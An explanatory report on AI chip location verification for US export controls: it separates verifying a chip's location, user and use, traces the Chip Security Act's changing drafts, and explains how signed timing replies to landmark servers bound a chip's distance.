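# What AI chip location verification can and cannot reveal about workloads

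## Location, user and use as three separate things to verify

AI chip location verification is any method that lets someone other than an advanced chip's holder confirm where the chip is. Interest in it comes from US export controls, which restrict sales of the best chips to China and some other countries but give officials few ways to track a chip after it leaves the seller. Most current proposals rely on timing a chip's signed reply to a server at a known location and on keeping a registry of which chip belongs at which site. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some kind of location check for exported chips. However, the reasons governments give for controlling the chips are mostly about what the chips compute, which a location check reveals only indirectly, if at all.

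### What the controls cover, and why

An AI chip, or accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to train and run AI models by performing enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. These chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), and the industry still calls them GPUs. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that export controls target data-centre chips like the H100, not the standard cards in gaming PCs. The US measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

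The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first restricted these chips in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later. The official grounds, as the US Department of Justice summarises them in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are to restrict items that could add significantly to another country's military potential or to nuclear proliferation. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a broader aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, whether military or civilian. Both aims concern how the chips are used, but the controls regulate where they are shipped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend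 on someone being able to verify end use and end user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted parties from getting the same computing power through the cloud, but do not themselves provide any of these abilities.

A permitted country is one where a given chip may lawfully be, with or without a licence, so whether a country is permitted depends on the chip and the licence as well as the place. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion there, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. A licensed chip in Singapore is still in a permitted country. Even China can be a permitted country for some chips. Since the bureau's *Revision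 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January 2026, the agency has considered applications to export chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 (a TPP below 21,000) to China case by case, instead of presuming denial.

### How a chip goes astray

Diversion usually starts with a sale that looks lawful. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches an end user, and that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. The distributors are few and large. The resellers are numerous, small and scattered around the world, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out, and the original seller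 is not liable for what a reseller does unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. (Knowledge here includes red flags that the seller took care not to look into.)

The largest case on the public record comes from an indictment that the Department of Justice announced in March 2026, and its claims remain allegations. According to the indictment, two employees of an American server manufacturer and an outside broker had a company in Southeast Asia order servers in its own name. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Taiwan and then to the buyer. The buyer used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China, while false documents named the buyer as the end user. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. To deceive auditors, the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands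 of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them.

A replica cannot return a cryptographically signed reply, which is much of the appeal of checking location electronically. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China over those two years, but the individual purchases that such checks would have to catch can be tiny. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

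### One rack, three questions

If the indictment in the Southeast Asian case is right, the paperwork misstated both where the servers were and which company was using them, so locating the servers would also have exposed the false user. In other cases, a chip could be at its declared location and still be used by someone other than the declared user.

Avellar and Grunewald distinguish three kinds of verification. End-location verification checks whether controlled chips remain in authorised places. End-user verification checks whether the organisations that acquire the chips, or get access to their computing power, are legitimate. End-use verification checks whether anyone is using that computing power for a prohibited purpose.

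A hypothetical rack of 64 AI chips shows how location, user and use can vary independently. The rack is in a data centre in Singapore, where it arrived under a valid licence. A port-logistics company rents the whole rack over a network and uses it to train a model that counts container ships in satellite photographs. In this case, the location, user and use are all legitimate.

The location can change while the user and the use stay the same. For example, the data centre's owner could sell the rack to a host in Shenzhen that keeps the old contract running. The logistics company would still log in and count ships as before, and it might not know that the rack had moved.

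The user could also change while the location and use stay the same. The logistics company could give its login to a shell company acting for a firm on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. If the rack stayed in Singapore and the firm also used it to count ships, the chips would reply to the timing server exactly as before.

The use can also change while the location and user stay the same. Suppose the logistics company keeps the same hall, tenancy and invoices but takes on a contract to identify missile launchers, and retrains its model on the rack to do so. A lawyer might argue that this work makes the company a military end user, so the user has changed too. The two categories probably do overlap in law here, but they still require separate evidence, because the company's name, owners and account have not changed and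 a check of those records would find nothing wrong.

Whether a chip's location, user and use are each correct are three yes-or-no questions, and any answer can change while the other two stay the same, so all eight combinations are physically possible. A critic of chip tracking wrote in Tech Policy Press that a GPU in a Singapore server could be running regional cloud services for an American company, or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. The critic concludes that location tracking should be dropped, which seems too strong, since a check that would have exposed warehouses full of dummy servers has some value. But the example does show that confirming a chip's location doesn't establish who is using it or for what.

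Parts of the American rules already treat location, user and use as separate. Quartz (2026) reported the agency's clarification in May that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even when its premises are elsewhere, a requirement that dates from 2023 and depends on the user. The November 2026 rule goes further and, according to Morrison Foerster, requires a licence when the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre, wherever it is, that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. (At 16,000 TPP a chip, the invented rack comes to about a twelfth of that.) The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round the shipment controls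 by using chips in third countries over a network.

The same rule also depends on how the chips are used. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Two Chinese companies could rent the same quantity of the same chips in the same building, one to rank shoes and the other to train a language model, and only the language model would trigger the licence requirement. Enforcing the rule therefore requires a way to tell the two uses apart.

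The tools for verifying users and uses are weaker than the tools for verifying location. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten verification methods that could be in place within about a year. Of the six location methods, they rate three, including timing-based checks, "high" for effectiveness. They rate none of the four user and use methods "high", and they rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business "low". The ratings are the researchers' own judgement and aren't based on trials, so the exact grades matter less than the gap between the two groups.

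Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours timing-based checks, told AI Frontiers that such a system would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". Burga offered this as reassurance about privacy, and it is a valid one, but it also means an inspector could not use the system to find out whether a chip was being used for weapons work.

### Four levels of workload

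"Use" covers several facts. A workload is the computation a chip performs, and it has a type, a size, a body of data and a purpose. Evidence that establishes one of these may not establish the others.

*Type* is the kind of job. In training, the chip adjusts a model's internal numbers. In serving, also called inference, it runs a finished model to answer requests. Regulation already recognizes this distinction to some extent. An applicant who wants to send H200-class chips to China must stipulate that the receiving facility will manage and limit the computing services it offers its customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security names model training and inference among those services.

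*Size* is the amount of arithmetic, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation (the letters stand for "floating-point operation"). It is easy to confuse the total with the speed, because the abbreviation for operations per second, FLOP/s, looks almost the same. TPP describes speed, or what a chip could do in a second. A FLOP count describes work done over a whole job. Avellar and Grunewald give the conversion:

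total FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach. If each of the 64 chips in the Singapore rack peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the job runs at 40 per cent utilisation, one day of work comes to 64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

*Data* is what goes into the computation, such as satellite photographs, DNA sequences, or a decade of customer emails. Two training jobs of identical size can use completely different data.

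*Purpose* is what somebody wants the result for. The prohibited uses that most worry Avellar and Grunewald, such as designing DNA sequences for a biological weapon or doing military-intelligence work, are matters of purpose. Purpose is hard to verify because much of it lies outside the machine. A model that finds ships at sea does the same arithmetic on the same photographs whether it is used by a fisheries inspector or a missile crew. An observer who knew the type, size and data of that workload perfectly would still have to find out who wants the answer, and would have to infer the purpose from circumstances. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research lab with unusually high compute use, which is only a reason to look closer.

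### Fine-tuning and the conversion run

A model is a long list of numbers, and training sets them. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with many more examples. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, while fine-tuning starts with the numbers of an already trained model and uses new examples, usually far fewer of them. The fine-tuned model keeps most of its earlier abilities, and the new examples add to them or redirect them. This is why a small company can have a capable specialised model without paying to train the general model it is based on.

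A conversion run is a fine-tuning run that adapts a civilian model to military or weapons work. The logistics company's second contract was one. Set beside an innocent job on the same rack, in which the company fine-tunes its ship-counting model for a new port, it looks like this:

| Level | Fine-tuning for a new port | Conversion run |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Training | Training |
| Size | A given number of FLOP | The same number of FLOP |
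| Data | Photographs of container terminals | Photographs of missile launchers |
| Purpose | Forecasting delays in port | Finding targets |

The example assumes that the sizes match. Real conversion runs will vary, and some may be large. But Avellar and Grunewald warn in a footnote that the computing power needed for some of the most concerning end uses, such as weapons of mass destruction, "may not be exceptionally large". They are discussing weapons development in general, not fine-tuning in particular, and they conclude that a determined group might find enough chips at home or buy them from smugglers. A group with small needs may also have no reason to smuggle chips, since it can use ones that are lawfully where they are supposed to be and would pass a location check.

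Advocates propose location verification as a way to catch smugglers, and it can be worth paying for on that basis. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, though with "significant shortcomings" even for this purpose. An alarm means, fairly clearly, that a chip is missing or somewhere it should not be, and that someone should go and look. The meaning of a clean result is much less clear. If every chip in the Singapore hall replies on time and matches its entry in the registry, it is still unclear what this reveals about what the chips compute.

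## Establishing what the Chip Security Act would require

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. It is two companion bills, H.R. 3447 in the House and S. 1705 in the Senate. Congressional leaders intend to enact it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress passes every year. The sponsors have rewritten the House version several times since May 2025. The first version would have required a study of ways to verify workloads, but the latest would not.

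### The route through Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025 with seven colleagues from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate bill. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate text, lists ten cosponsors as of February 2026, including Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Elizabeth Warren. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week before the committee acted, prosecutors had announced the indictment in the Southeast Asian server case, whose defendants include a co-founder of the server maker Super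 Micro.

Huizenga had already drafted the bill as an amendment to the previous year's NDAA in August 2025, but it did not become law. He tried again with his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June 2026, which he offered to the House's defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The House passed that defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

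*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes a plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures aimed at China into the NDAA. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that leaders may release the defence package within days. Until they do, the June 2026 amendment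 is the best guide to the Act's wording, though the negotiators may have changed it.

### Which chips, and what a check would have to show

The US gives each type of controlled product an Export Control Classification Number. The June text covers advanced chips under 3A090, computers and other products containing them under 4A090, several related entries, and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, and it excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. The Act would not apply to chips in the United States. It would apply to a chip already abroad only when someone re-exported it or transferred it within the foreign country where it was located.

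The sponsors have also changed what a check must establish. The first version, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), required every covered chip to carry a mechanism for "location verification" before export. The June 2026 text instead requires a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary of Commerce names.

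The new wording requires less. Suppose the owner of the 64-chip rack in Singapore moved it to Jakarta without telling anyone. Under the May 2025 text, an exporter who learned of the move would have had to report it, because the chips were no longer at the place named in the licence application. The June 2026 text would require only a mechanism that shows the rack is not in China or another destination of concern, and Indonesia is not one unless the Secretary adds it. The move might still breach the licence, but the mechanism would not have to detect it. Ruling out a whole country is easier than confirming that a chip is in a particular building, so a fairly coarse measurement could satisfy the law.

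### Methods and deadlines

The first text named no methods. A redraft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced a list that has survived with small changes. ("ANS" stands for an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces a bill's whole text.) The June 2026 version of the list reads, in substance:

- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site;
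- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another body that the Secretary considers reliable;
- "ping-based" verification, in which the chip answers a timed signal from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

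"Attestation" in the bill means a company's statement about its inventory, not a cryptographic proof from the chip. American companies and their subsidiaries may rely on attestation only if they certify that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

The Commerce Department would choose among the methods, and could set different ones for different regions and companies. For example, it might require only a periodic statement from an American cloud provider with a data center in Singapore, but require a small local reseller there to install software that answers pings. The Act would not direct the department to require any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. The law could therefore operate without any electronic tracking for some or even all holders, although it is often described as a chip-tracking mandate.

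Physical checks can work well if the holder doesn't know when they are coming. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a holder could prepare for them. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, because a holder with enough notice could set out replicas, as the conspirators in the Southeast Asian case allegedly did.

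Rehman also complains about the deadlines, which have grown. The May 2025 text gave Commerce 180 days to impose location verification. The version the committee approved in March 2026 and the June text both allow a year. If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by 29 July 2027, propose regulations by 27 September, and issue a final rule by the end of that year. A second assessment, on whether to strengthen the mechanisms, would be due by the end of 2028, and any resulting requirement could come as late as the end of 2030. Commerce could act before any of these deadlines.

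Two phrases give the department further discretion. The required techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, which limits the first rule to methods that exist now. The June text also calls for verification to the extent consistent with Commerce's own report to Congress, replacing the March text's "to the maximum extent practicable". If the report recommended only audits, audits would apparently be enough. The Secretary could also waive any requirement, with 30 days' notice to Congress, after finding, among other things, that it unduly burdened American competitiveness.

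The table shows the main changes side by side. The middle column describes *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), the clean text that Huizenga prepared for the previous year's defence bill.

| | May 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check establishes | Location | Location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
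| Named methods | None | Audits, company certifications, pings, others | Audits, company attestations, pings, others |
| Duty to report a change of user | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power to record location and end user | Yes | Yes | Yes, and broader |
| Study of workload verification | Yes | No | No |
| Clause on kill switches and geofencing | No | Yes | Yes |

### The clauses on users

Every version of the bill allows, but does not require, the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". Earlier versions let the Secretary demand information for the record only from holders of export licences or other authorisations. The latest version, from June, extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips, including the distributors and resellers through whom chips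 tend to disappear.

However, the text does not define "end-user". In the Singapore example, the term could mean the data centre's owner, who possesses the rack, or the port-logistics company, which rents all of it. A record naming only the owner would be accurate but reveal nothing about the tenant. Commerce would have to define the term in its regulations.

The reporting duty has shrunk. The May 2025 text obliged licence holders to tell Commerce promptly if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its licensed location, had been diverted to a different user, or had been tampered with. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce "may" require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, including where there is evidence of tampering. The clause no longer includes a change of user within a permitted country.

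The June text requires the first assessment to identify mechanisms for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip, and "accessed" could cover remote use by a tenant in another country. But the recommendations that Commerce must then make are about detecting diversion and smuggling, so the assessment could discuss access without leading to any rule about it.

### What happened to workload verification

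The May 2025 text required Commerce to assess, within a year, which further mechanisms exported chips should carry. These included "workload verification methods", which the bill did not define. If Commerce judged any mechanism appropriate, it had to make that mechanism mandatory within two years of finishing the assessment. Exported chips might therefore have had to carry some form of workload check about three years after enactment.

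The phrase is absent from the August 2025 and June 2026 texts. The stated aims of the assessment also narrowed. In May 2025 they included preventing and detecting the "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, but by August this had become detecting their diversion. The May and August texts also included the broader aim of serving any national security objective the Secretary thought appropriate, which is missing from the June 2026 list.

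Commerce could still study workload checks. Under the June text, it would have to examine any other method that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which is broad enough to include them. But it would not have to consider workload checks specifically, and the text now says that it "may", rather than "shall", require any promising method it finds. It would also have to give priority to reducing confidentiality risks, which are greater for a mechanism that inspects a customer's computation than for one that times a reply.

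According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Senate bill still includes workload verification in the one-year assessment that Commerce would carry out with the Defense Department. The study would return if the NDAA negotiators used the Senate's wording. That seems unlikely, because Faisal describes the measure now heading for the NDAA as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which resembles the later House texts that accept inventories as a method.

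The Act also addresses use indirectly, by taking its definition of "in-country transfer" from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which counts a change of end use or end user within one country as a transfer. If the logistics company switches from counting ships to finding missile launchers, that change might count as a transfer, and the chips would then need a security mechanism. But the mechanism would only have to show that the chips had not gone to a destination of concern, and since they had not left Singapore, it would report nothing wrong.

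The June text contains one clause about military use. It would require the Secretary of Defense to report each year on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, uses AI and exploits access to American and allied chips. The clause does not require any chip to be checked, so the Pentagon would have to get the information by other means.

### Kill switches and geofencing

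A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a geofence would make it stop working outside an approved area. The idea of disabling chips was part of the proposal before there was a bill. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 of a plan for two sets of rules, one to track chips and another to prevent unlicensed ones from booting up. The bill as introduced went less far and called only for a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The July 2025 redraft then added a rule of construction, which is a clause that tells officials and courts how to read a law. In its present form it says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that "meaningfully undermine"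 its cybersecurity. (The 2025 versions had "undermine" without the adverb.)

Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, states that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This overstates the clause, which provides only that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, not that the Secretary may not require one. The June text adds that the Act does not limit the government's other enforcement powers under the 2018 export-control law. The Act would not change whether those powers support a kill-switch mandate.

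As written, the Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not stop it from computing. A failed check could lead to a report, an investigation and penalties while the chip kept running.

### How much smuggling there is

No version of the bill gives a figure for the scale of chip diversion. The July 2025 redraft described diversion as "a significant and growing issue", but the June 2026 version omits that statement.

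Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, far more than prosecutors have alleged in any single case. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 (an assumed round figure), the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Southeast Asian case would have held 62,500 chips, or about a seventh of the estimate. The rest would have to have travelled by less well documented routes. The Tribune's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* mentions another case that lawmakers have cited, a November 2025 indictment alleging shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. But court cases show only the minimum amount of smuggling, and their number depends on how hard officials look. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the Bureau of Industry and Security has been so short of resources that a crackdown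 on smuggling has been almost impossible.

So the total is very uncertain, but there is much less doubt that large-scale smuggling exists. In May 2025, The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China. According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

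The case for some kind of check does not depend much on whether the true number of smuggled chips is 60,000 or 450,000. The number would matter more later, in judging whether the Act had worked. None of the assessments in the June text includes an estimate of how many chips are smuggled, so Commerce might count failed checks without knowing what share of the smuggling they represented.

### The dispute over feasibility and backdoors

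Supporters present the Act as a way to make existing controls enforceable. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argues that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged members to vote for the bill, also emphasises detecting and preventing smuggling. The 2025 texts included a commercial argument as well, that better verification could allow larger and faster shipments to allies. Under the June text, Commerce would still consider looser controls for chips that carry the mechanisms.

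Mast's argument concerns who ends up using the chips, but the required check concerns which country they are in. The check could detect servers smuggled to China for a military laboratory, but it would not reveal that the laboratory was renting the same servers in Malaysia. The Chip Security Act alone therefore would not fully address Mast's concern. Supporters have a partial answer in the AI Overwatch Act, which would be part of the same defence package and also addresses remote access by Chinese companies.

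The industry's main objection is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The objection has some merit for electronic tracking of hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may not want to cooperate. It has less merit against the bill as a whole, because audits and inventories are neither new nor infeasible, and the text limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. If the association is right about electronic tracking, companies could still comply with the Act, but the law would be weaker because it would rely on inspections of the kind that the Southeast Asian buyers allegedly fooled.

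Foster was more optimistic in 2025, before the bill's introduction, telling Reuters that the technology for tracking was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts Reuters interviewed agreed. A chip that can sign a reply has most of what a ping needs, but this does not show how well the whole system would work against a holder trying to defeat it.

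The other objection is that location checks could make chips less secure. A check needs software or firmware that answers requests from outside the data centre, and a flaw in that code could give an attacker a way in. Nvidia has summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that supporters want the same thing and points to the rule of construction. This reply deals reasonably well with the fear that the Act would compel companies to build a kill switch, but less well with the worry about accidental flaws, which can also work as backdoors.

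The bill's timetable makes this worry harder to dismiss. Commerce must consult security experts before it writes the first rule, but the bill doesn't explicitly require an analysis of whether a method could introduce "new vulnerabilities" until the second assessment, which is due up to a year after the first mechanisms become compulsory. Moving that analysis earlier would add little burden. The worry barely applies to holders whose chips Commerce checks by audit, because an inspection adds no code to the chip.

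On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review published Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives had acknowledged in private discussions that the company could implement the location requirements. "They never put anything in writing," Foster said, but when technical safeguards came up their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the main points of Foster's account.

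This is one side's recollection of unrecorded conversations, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill. It is still plausible, because on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software, which can track processors for US government audits. A company planning such a requirement could hardly have thought all tracking impossible. But "this" in Foster's quotation could mean anything from a chip that answers a ping to a system that reliably locates a chip whose owner is trying to hide it, and Foster gives no distances or error rates.

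## Measuring where a chip is from signal delay

A ping check works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), it must be within about 600 km of that server, because a signal could not travel farther and return in that time. The check gives only a maximum distance, so whether it is good enough depends mostly on how far away the nearest restricted country is.

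Researchers first worked out such checks for cloud storage, to find out whether a provider had moved a customer's files abroad to save money. Most proposals for AI chips build on a report that Brass and Aarne published in April 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

Satellite positioning would locate a chip much more precisely than signal delay, but a dishonest holder can falsify it. IAPS puts the usual error of GPS at 3 to 100 metres, against 10 to 1,000 km for signal delay. A GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals, so anyone who feeds it false signals controls the position it reports. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and researchers have built a working spoofing device for about $200. Data-centre walls also often block the signals. Internet addresses have a similar weakness, because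 a holder can change which network a connection appears to come from by sending the traffic through a relay in another country. A relay is much less useful against a timing check, because the detour delays the reply.

### One check, step by step

Before selling a chip, the manufacturer gives it a secret key and keeps the matching public key. The chip signs messages with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip, a process called cryptographic attestation.

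The fullest account of the procedure is an unsigned implementation note that happens to share its title with the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Leaving out the set-up, a check goes like this:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place, generates a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
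3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives. The elapsed time is the round-trip time, or RTT.
4. The landmark checks the signature against the public key of the chip that ought to be answering.
5. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest RTT.
6. The landmark converts that RTT into a maximum distance, which gives a circle on the map. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles.

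The random number has to be new each time because otherwise the holder could record a reply, move the chip, and play the recording back. The landmark keeps the shortest RTT from 20 replies because congestion can only lengthen an RTT, so the shortest one includes the least delay unrelated to distance.

The measurement needs only the landmark's clock, as IAPS points out. IAPS also describes a version in which the chip stamps its message with the current time, but that requires trusting a clock in the holder's possession.

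AI chips are poor at running internet connections, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to relay the messages. According to the implementation note, this processor should only relay signatures and never be able to produce them. If it could sign, the check would locate the processor rather than the AI chip, which could be elsewhere. The owner also has to let the landmark's messages through the data centre's firewall, which would normally block them.

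### From milliseconds to kilometres

The conversion from time to distance uses one formula:

distance ≤ v × (RTT − guaranteed processing time) / 2

Here v is the signal's speed, and we divide by 2 because the signal covers the distance twice. The reply may take a different route from the challenge, but the limit still holds because the two journeys together must cover at least twice the straight-line distance.

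The guaranteed processing time is the shortest time in which the chip could produce its signature. The signal isn't travelling during that time, so the landmark can subtract it from the reply time, but if it subtracts too much, the chip could be beyond the calculated limit. Suppose the landmark subtracts 1 ms from a 4 ms reply, but the holder has found a way to produce the signature in 0.5 ms. At the speed of light, the formula gives a limit of 450 km, but the chip could be 525 km away. Subtracting nothing is the safest choice, but it makes the circle wider.

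The choice of v involves a similar trade-off. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in free space and about 200 in ordinary glass fibre. Most internet traffic between cities goes through fibre, so 200 is realistic and gives a smaller circle. But radio and laser links carry signals at close to 300, so a holder with a good enough link of that kind could be outside that circle, and only 300 gives a firm limit on the distance.

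For the 4 ms reply to Kuala Lumpur, with nothing subtracted, the chip can be at most 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km away, or 400 km at fibre speed. Shenzhen is some 2,500 km away. A signal would need almost 17 ms to get there and back even in free space, so the chip is not in Shenzhen. The island of Hainan is closer, at about 1,900 km, but still well beyond the 600 km limit.

The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* rearranges the formula to find the longest reply time a checker can accept, which is the round-trip distance to the export-control boundary divided by 300 km per millisecond. The post measures that distance from the chip, but measuring from the landmark is safer because the landmark is at the centre of the circle. The two distances are about the same only if the landmark is close to the chip.

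IAPS gives rough distances for three pairs of places that are awkwardly close together. With Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen added, the longest acceptable replies are:

| Landmark | Place to exclude | Distance | Reply must be under (free space) | Reply must be under (fibre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | Shenzhen | 2,500 km | 16.7 ms | 25 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 4 ms | 6 ms |
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
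| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 0.67 ms | 1 ms |

A reply that is more than fast enough in Malaysia might therefore prove nothing in South Korea or Poland.

The implementation note proposes replacing the fixed speed with a calibrated one. The landmarks regularly time signals to each other over known distances and fit a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay. About 95 per cent of the observations fall below the curve. The resulting circles are smaller and reflect local conditions, but they are no longer certain to contain the chip, because about one observation in twenty lies beyond the curve. An unusually direct private line could make a chip look closer than it is, so the calibrated circle might exclude its true position. The fixed speed rules out this error on ordinary fibre, however direct the line, because light in the fibre travels no faster than that.

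### Several landmarks, and the problem of Singapore

A second landmark helps when its circle overlaps only part of the first. Suppose landmarks in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, 300 km apart, each place a chip within 200 km. The overlap is a lens-shaped area between the two cities, 100 km wide along the line joining them. Every point in it is at least 100 km from both landmarks. If the chip was supposed to be next to the Singapore landmark, the checker now knows it isn't. But if the Singapore circle has a radius of 150 km and the Kuala Lumpur circle 600 km, the small circle lies entirely inside the large one, and the second measurement adds nothing.

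The 64-chip rack in Singapore would be easy to place in the right region but hard to place in the right country. If the rack responds to a Singapore landmark in 1 ms, it is within 150 km of that landmark, or within 100 km if the signal travels through fibre. That rules out Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, which is nearly 900 km away. It does not rule out the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across the strait and about 20 km from central Singapore, or the Indonesian island of Batam, which is not much further.

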